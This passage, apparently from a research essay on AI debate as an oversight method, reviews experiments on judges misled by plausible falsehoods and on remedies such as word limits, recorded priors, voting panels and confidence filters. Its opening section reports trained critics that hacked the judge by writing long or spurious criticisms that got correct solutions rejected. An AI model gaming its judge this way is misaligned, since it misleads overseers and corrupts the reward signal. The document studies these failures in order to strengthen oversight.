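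This is encouraging evidence about debaters that can choose their answers, and it comes from actual training. However, the judge's mistakes were about mathematical solutions, where the critic could point to a faulty step that the judge could check. Those mistakes may not resemble a person's belief about masks or a reader's expectations of a crime story.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. The solver was probably right on more than half of these problems, so the critic must have persuaded the judge to reject many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solvers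 became more accurate but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped the problem. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for this. The word limit can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle point clearly. This could be a bigger problem when the judge starts with a false intuition, since a debater can appeal to common sense in a sentence but may need several paragraphs to explain why it is wrong.

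## What reduces errors caused by a plausible wrong answer?

Limiting the length of criticisms stopped a trained critic from overwhelming its judge, but it doesn't address the judge's prior beliefs. Other remedies change how the judge decides, how many judges vote, or which verdicts a supervisor keeps. Some raise overall accuracy but make errors on counterintuitive questions more common.

### Writing down the prior

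If judges give their probabilities before the debate, a supervisor can tell a judge who started out wrong from one whom the debaters misled. The supervisor can also pick the winner by subtracting the judge's opening log-odds from the closing ones and rewarding the side the judge moved toward. The lighthouse judge gave the wrecking 70% before the debate and 60% after it, so the honest debater would win. Recchia and colleagues used this difference as one of three measures of how well people evaluated an AI's answers, though not to reward debaters.

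Scoring debaters by how far they move the judge's belief picks the same winner as a judge who ignores the prior. In the earlier probability example, this helps the honest side on counterintuitive questions but lowers overall accuracy, so the method suits training better than answering questions. It also fails if the judge discounts evidence against the original belief, because two equally strong opposing arguments would then strengthen that belief.

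A judge who has recorded a prior of 80% may feel bound to defend it. Asking for beliefs first made no apparent difference when people rated short political arguments, but none of the debate experiments described so far randomly chose which judges to ask. A supervisor could avoid the problem by asking a separate group of similar people for their priors instead. Their answers would show which questions are counterintuitive, but not what a particular judge believes.

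It also matters who sees the judge's probabilities. Michael and colleagues showed them to both debaters, which helps an honest debater find the judge's misconception and a dishonest one exploit it. Carro and colleagues kept them hidden in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Waiting another round

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a third of the wrong verdicts (about 8 of 24) came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers. The debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning behind those verdicts. One remedy, which Michael and colleagues did not test, would be to require another round before a judge could stop in either situation. If the extra round had corrected all 8 errors and done no harm, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some judges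 would have stayed wrong and others might have been talked out of a right answer.

Judges had some reason to stop early. Each extra round lowered a judge's score by 0.05 points, and a judge who was 99% sure could expect to gain only about 0.08 points even from a round that settled the question. Overconfident judges therefore see little value in continuing, although they most need to hear a reply. A compulsory round prevents them from stopping before they hear one.

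The rule would matter most where the opening statements don't respond to each other, as in these debates. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's first statement already answered the proposed solution, which may be why later rounds changed almost no verdicts. Waiting also wouldn't help a judge who already takes several rounds to decide and holds the same wrong belief throughout.

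### Showing both sides, or suggesting what to check

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple ways to help people who know an AI's answer and expect it to be right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting freely with a language model. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%.

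Reading both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that people who had seen both sides were more accurate on those questions, with no matching loss when the model was right. Seeing both sides also made people defer less to the model. Their log-odds on its answer rose by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for people who had not seen both sides. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 74% instead of 83%.

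The evidence is limited because the researchers had not planned this accuracy comparison in advance, and each person faced only one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand. People got 72 of those 192 questions right, but in 20 of the 72 cases the model had given the correct answer during the chat. Extra doubt also makes judgments worse when the AI is usually right. The people who saw both arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), so their stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

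The second experiment gave people much more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks and doing about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them read GPT-4's answer and reasoning before the research. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating to check its answer. Those who received these suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't (p = 0.19). The suggestions made people slower to accept GPT-4's right answers but no more resistant to its wrong ones.

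Poor suggestions are part of the explanation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. A model that can't locate its own mistake may also give poor suggestions for finding it.

More worryingly, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. One participant explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, but some of it could be reasonable. If people find a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, someone who is 75% confident and finds none should become 83% confident, even if the answer is wrong. People who do find one should become much less confident, though, and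 the average log-odds across all the wrong answers should fall. In the experiment, the average rose, so people either read the evidence in GPT-4's favour or overestimated their chances of finding a mistake.

Neither experiment tested a debate in which the two sides reply to each other. The results suggest that a second argument can weaken undue trust in an AI, while sending people to check a claim they already believe may strengthen it.

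### Letting several people vote

A panel can outvote a judge who has an unusual false belief. To estimate how much this helps, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 panels of three. The members of each panel had read the same debate but never met. The researchers counted each panel's majority verdict, then repeated the count with votes weighted by confidence. The numbers of correct panels below are calculated from the reported percentages.

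| General belief held by most of the panel | Majority vote before | Majority vote after | Weighted vote before | Weighted vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 24 of 36 | 30 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| False | 7 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| All panels | 43.06% | 62.50% | 45.83% | 65.28% |

Both overall gains are significant (p = .028), but most of each gain comes from the debate. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability:

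3p² − 2p³

At p = 45% this gives 43%, and at p = 58% it gives 62%, close to the panels' accuracy before and after the debate. The rise from 45% to 58% also matches the individual members' 13-point gain. On this estimate, voting added only about 4 points to the final accuracy. Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference after the debate, producing only two more correct panels out of 72.

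Panels on which most people held the false general belief were still wrong more often than right. This is because, under the formula, voting reduces errors when each judge is right more than half the time but adds to them when each is right less often than that.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which judges give the intuitive answer an 80% prior probability and weigh evidence perfectly. Each panel member now judges a separate debate on the same question, so their errors are independent.

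| Question | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answer true | 95% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Intuitive answer false | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Four in five intuitive | 84% | 86% | 85% |

On counterintuitive questions, the dishonest side would win 73% of the time with a seven-judge panel, up from 61% with a single judge. In training, this would strengthen the reward for arguing for the falsehood. A supervisor who looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because that row shows a slight improvement with panels.

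Adding judges with different priors works better than adding more judges with the same prior. If one of the three judges instead gives the intuitive answer only a 20% probability, the panel's accuracy rises from 34% to 61% on counterintuitive questions and falls from 99% to 94% on intuitive ones. The supervisor has to find someone who really holds the opposing view, which may be difficult when nearly everyone shares the same belief.

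### Letting judges talk

Group discussion did not improve accuracy in a further experiment by Carro and colleagues, though it might have helped if someone had noticed what the others missed. In the experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 62.99% before the discussion and 62.20% after it, because 6 people corrected a wrong answer and 7 gave up a right one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Another 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.29% to 57.14%, which could easily be due to chance.

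The researchers wrote true or false beliefs into the language-model judges' instructions. Judges with true beliefs had a one-judge majority in half the panels, and judges with false beliefs had one in the other half, so overall accuracy near 50% is largely a result of the design. Identical panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels mixed five models and gave each judge a demographic persona.

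| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges, consensus required | 48.96% | 44.04% |
| Three identical judges | 50.51% | 50.00% |
| Seven identical judges | 50.94% | 48.09% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.51% | 63.13% |
| Seven diverse judges | 58.26% | 64.29% |

The first row counts panel decisions, and the others count individual judges. Only the loss from forced consensus (p = .022) and the gain for seven diverse judges (p = .006) are significant after correction for multiple tests. Three identical judges reached 53.79% accuracy with simple voting and 55.30% with weighted voting, but neither result was significantly better than before the debate. Using seven judges instead of three did not significantly improve final accuracy under any protocol.

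Forced consensus lowered accuracy mostly in panels where the majority held a true belief, from 92.55% to 81.91%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it did not. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong, although a supervisor could send a deadlocked question to someone else. About 16 of the 386 panels deadlocked. Across all panels, discussion turned 24 right decisions into wrong ones, so up to two-thirds of these may have been deadlocks.

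The gain for diverse panels should also be read with caution. The seven-judge panels were already at 61.26% before the debate, so part of the gain from discussion made up for a loss, and the rest put them 3 points above where they started. Members of panels with a false majority started at 57.22% and ended at 56.85%. The diverse judges had also adopted their assigned false beliefs less fully, so they heard more correct answers from each other. Because the panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which helped.

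Still, diversity changed how often minority judges switched answers. In panels of seven identical judges, 16.5% of minority judges who were right abandoned the right answer, while 8.6% of those who were wrong adopted it. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of one model may simply follow the majority, because they offer each other few arguments they wouldn't have produced themselves.

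### Keeping only confident verdicts

A supervisor can also discard verdicts that the judge is unsure about. For Carro and colleagues' human judges, this filter raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but kept only the most confident 27.6% of verdicts. The percentages imply that 60 of 217 verdicts were kept and 45 of those were right, which gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 84% for the filtered accuracy. The 157 discarded verdicts were right only 56% of the time, so dropping them lost little.

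The filter works badly when the judge's confidence comes from a false belief. Suppose the judge from the probability example keeps only verdicts with at least 85% confidence. On the usual mix of questions, this keeps 59% of verdicts and raises accuracy from 84% to 94%. On counterintuitive questions, however, accuracy among the kept verdicts falls from 39% to 28%. The judge needs strong evidence to overcome its prior and reach 85% confidence in the true answer, but only a little misleading evidence to reach 85% confidence in the false one.

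The language-model panels show an extreme version of this problem. Among judges assigned a true belief, a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the protocol. Among judges assigned a false belief, this happened only 10% to 37% of the time, so a filter that kept their least confident verdicts would have been more accurate than one that kept their most confident.

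Filtering is therefore safer when the supervisor also knows the judges' priors. A confident verdict that matches a strong prior may reflect the prior alone, so a second opinion is more useful there than for a confident verdict against the judge's prior, which probably reflects something in the debate.

### Comparing how the two sides frame the question

Judges could also compare the two sides' framings before deciding. In the lighthouse debate, the judge would write down both stories and ask how well each explains the burned letter. A keeper planning a wreck might burn it to hide evidence, and a keeper protecting the pilot might burn it to save his job. Suppose the judge first treated the burning as twice as likely under the wreck story as under the other but, after comparing the stories, thinks it is only 1.25 times as likely. If nothing else changed, the judge's final probability for the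 rescue would rise from 40% to 52%, which reverses the verdict.

Comparing the two framings targets general assumptions that an opening probability doesn't reveal, such as the belief that people burn letters out of guilt. It takes the judge some time, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether it improves verdicts. It could go wrong if the judge describes both framings and checks neither, much as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings summarised the critic's objection without verifying it. The comparison therefore has to lead to a question the judge can check, such as whether the keeper mentions the pilot's job anywhere in the story. Judges in the detective-story experiment who concentrated on physical evidence did better than the rest, which fits this advice but doesn't prove that it works.

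Elasky and colleagues propose auditing a debate system before anyone relies on it, to test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They care most about stopping judges from approving wrong answers, because approval teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. For plausible falsehoods, the audit would need to include questions on which the judge starts out wrong, because a judge whose common sense already gives the right answer can pass without checking the critic's claims.
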